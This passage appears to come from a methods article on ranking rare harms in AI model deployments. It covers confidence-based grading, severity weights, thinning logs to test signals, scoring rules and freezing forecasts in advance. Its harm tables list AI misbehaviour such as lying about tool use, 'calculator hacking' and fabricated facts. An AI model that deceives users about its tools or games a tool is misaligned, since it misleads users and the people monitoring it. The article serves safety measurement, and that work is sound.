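With $\kappa$ = 0.95, the rule gives violent and non-violent wrongdoing the same grade, even though there is a 99% chance that violent wrongdoing is more common. Grades have to be consistent, so if the rule graded violent wrongdoing higher, it would also have to rank violence, a separate category, below violent wrongdoing or above non-violent wrongdoing. Neither order is certain enough, so the expected loss on those other comparisons is greater than the gain from separating the two kinds of wrongdoing.

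Smaller samples support fewer grades. A typical sample of 10,000 turns might contain 11, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 cases of the nine harms. With $\kappa$ = 0.95 and no other evidence, the team could justify only two grades, and it wouldn't be clear where to put the boundary.

*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) used this method to grade 97 US employers on racial bias in how often they contacted job applicants. It limited the chance of misranking a random pair of firms to 5%. Four grades explained nearly half the variation between firms.

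### Severity and the cost of missing a grave harm

To rank by expected harm, a team multiplies every plausible rate by the category's severity weight before comparing categories. If stalking in the three-harm example is three times as severe as the other two harms, its plausible scores are 33 and 21. Its score is then always higher than fraud's and has a 77.5% chance of being higher than that of deletions. Its expected rank moves from 2.20, last of the three, to about 1.2. If experts disagree about severity, the team can also draw the weights from the range of their answers, which will widen the rank intervals.

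Some mistakes are also worse than others. Failing to investigate a common and dangerous harm usually costs far more than investigating a harm that turns out to be rare. Hull and Kolesár discuss a loss function that prices the two errors separately. Applied to harms, it tells the team to investigate when the chance that the rate is above some limit exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of a needless investigation}}{\text{cost of a needless investigation} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

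If missing a harm is 19 times as bad as investigating one needlessly, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. With a limit of 30 per 100,000, the team would investigate the poorly measured harm in the first example, which has a 6% chance of being above that limit. It wouldn't investigate the well-measured one, even though its combined estimate is higher.

Shrinkage can be risky for grave harms because it can worsen the estimates for unusual categories. Hull and Kolesár's formula shows that when sampling error and the true differences between categories have the same variance, shrinkage worsens the estimate for any category more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the average. A team that must avoid a large error on one particular harm should therefore grade more turns for it instead of relying on data from other categories.

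### Thinning common harms to test the signals

A team can't check its ranking of harms it has never seen, but it can make common harms artificially scarce in the logs and see how well the method ranks those. This is called *thinning*.

Suppose a team has graded 700,000 turns. It can test its ranking method on the harms that appear often enough to rank by count. It draws a random 10,000 turns, which contain about 11 cases of sexual content, 4 of hate and 1 or 2 of violent wrongdoing. It ranks these harms using only that sample and the indirect signals, then compares the result with their order in the other 690,000 turns. Repeating this with many random samples shows how often each signal improves the ranking.

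Thinning can also show when a team trusts its signals too much. Hate and violent wrongdoing would make a useful test. Hate is more common, and in a sample of 10,000 turns, the counts alone put the two in the right order about 78% of the time. The previous model's rates put them in the wrong order, at 17.9 per 100,000 for hate and 25.0 for violent wrongdoing. If the sample contains 4 cases of hate and 2 of violent wrongdoing, the combined estimates with *a* = 2 are 28 and 22 per 100,000, which is the right order. With *a* = 10, which gives the previous rates more weight, they are 21 and 24, which is still the wrong order.

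Henderson and Newton did something similar when they ranked basketball players by free-throw shooting at mid-season and checked the results against the whole season. By the end of December, Brian Roberts had made all 18 of his free throws. R-values ranked him second, and shrunken estimates ranked him twelfth. He finished the season with the best percentage of any player who met ESPN's threshold. R-values also did better overall at identifying the best shooters. However, the full-season data included the first half, which favored players who started well. Comparing the kept turns only with the remaining ones avoids this problem.

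The team should thin the signals as well. If it replayed the same number of conversations for every category, its forecast for sexual content (92.1 per 100,000) would be based on about 70 times as many cases as its forecast for extremism (1.3). Without thinning, the replays would look more reliable for rare harms than they are.

Repeated sampling doesn't add new categories of harm, so a signal that works for seven common harms has still passed only seven tests, and those tests are related. Thinning also can't reveal grader errors that affect both parts of the data.

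Most importantly, thinning can't validate the ranking for harms far rarer than the ones tested, because it makes the data scarce without changing what caused the harm. Thinned sexual content still comes from ordinary users making a common request. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations may come from a few determined attackers or an unusual software fault, so a signal that predicts sexual content could easily miss it.

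### Scoring forecasts of rare and common harms

The choice of scoring rule can decide which signal appears to be better. For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used a likelihood score, which depends on how probable a forecast made the observed counts. If $q$ is the real rate and $p$ the forecast, both per 100,000 turns, the forecast's extra loss compared with a perfect one is approximately

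$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} - (q - p)$$

The next table applies this formula to the published GPT-5.4 rates. A miss of 2.5× means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 2.5.

| Category | Real rate | Simulation's miss | Loss | Previous rate's miss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 2.5× | 105 | 1.2× | 5 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 1.04× | 0.2 | 3.2× | 98 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 21× | 73 | 3.2× | 17 |
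| Extremism | 4.6 | 3.5× | 2.5 | 5.1× | 3.8 |

Simulation's error on extremism was proportionally larger than its error on fabricated facts, but the resulting penalty was about a fortieth as large. Fabricated facts and lying about tools account for 63% of the total absolute difference between the two methods' scores across all 20 categories, while extremism accounts for 0.4%. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have the better total instead of the worse one.

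Extremism has so little weight because it is rare, even though chance can't explain the error in its forecast rate. If the graders labelled 700,000 turns, the observed count was over 40 million times as likely at the real rate as at the forecast rate.

The likelihood score is still useful because a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest estimate. A team can keep that advantage and give rare harms more influence by multiplying each category's loss by a weight chosen in advance. The miss on extremism would count as much as the one on fabricated facts if extremism had about 42 times the weight. Some teams might consider that reasonable because of extremism's severity.

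Williams and colleagues say that in practice they care more about large proportional errors, and they use proportional error for most of their descriptive results. This measure treats a threefold miss the same whether the harm is common or rare, but it works badly when the team finds no cases, because the result then depends on the smoothing. Suppose the forecast is 1 per 100,000 and the team finds no cases. With 10,000 turns, the smoothed rate is 5 per 100,000 and the forecast looks five times too low. With 700,000 turns, the smoothed rate is 0.07 per 100,000 and the same forecast looks 14 times too high.

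It may be better to score a ranking only on the pairs of harms that the real data can order. The five grades in the last column of the nine-harm table separate 29 of the 36 pairs. Deployment simulation ordered all 29 correctly, the previous model's rates ordered 28, and the raw Challenging Prompts scores ordered 24, with one tie.

### Freezing forecasts before the results arrive

A team that has seen the real rates can easily find reasons to change a grader, drop an awkward category or prefer a different score. Recording the forecasts and the scoring rule in advance makes such changes visible.

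The April forecasts for GPT-5.4 by Williams and colleagues initially seemed more accurate than the previous model's rates, though not significantly (p = 0.20). The team then found that it had entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting that number alone made the simulation forecasts slightly less accurate than the previous rates (p = 0.66). The error had favoured the team's own method, and researchers are least likely to look for mistakes of that kind.

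For a ranking, the team should also fix the severity weights, the list length and the penalty for a wrong order. It should fix the measurement dates too, because whether a ranking looks right could depend on the week in which it is checked. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after its release. In earlier deployments, they found that a typical category's rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

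### When acting on a ranking changes the rates

Acting on a ranking can make it look wrong later. If a team ranks fraud first and then trains the model to refuse more fraud requests, fraud may fall to fifth place by the time anyone checks. The ranking could also seem more accurate than it was if the team improves its fraud grader and catches cases it used to miss, because the measured rate will rise even if the real one doesn't.

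Published rankings have had similar effects elsewhere. Hull and Kolesár cite evidence that rankings give hospitals an incentive to turn away sicker patients, and that some schools have changed which pupils take tests. If an AI company judges its product teams by these rankings, the teams may prefer fixes that satisfy the grader over fixes that prevent harm.

The simplest solution is to check the ranking against traffic from before the team acted on it. If that isn't possible, the team can have the old version of the model answer a sample of new conversations without showing the replies to users. The team can then run the original graders on those replies to estimate how common each harm would have been if it had done nothing.
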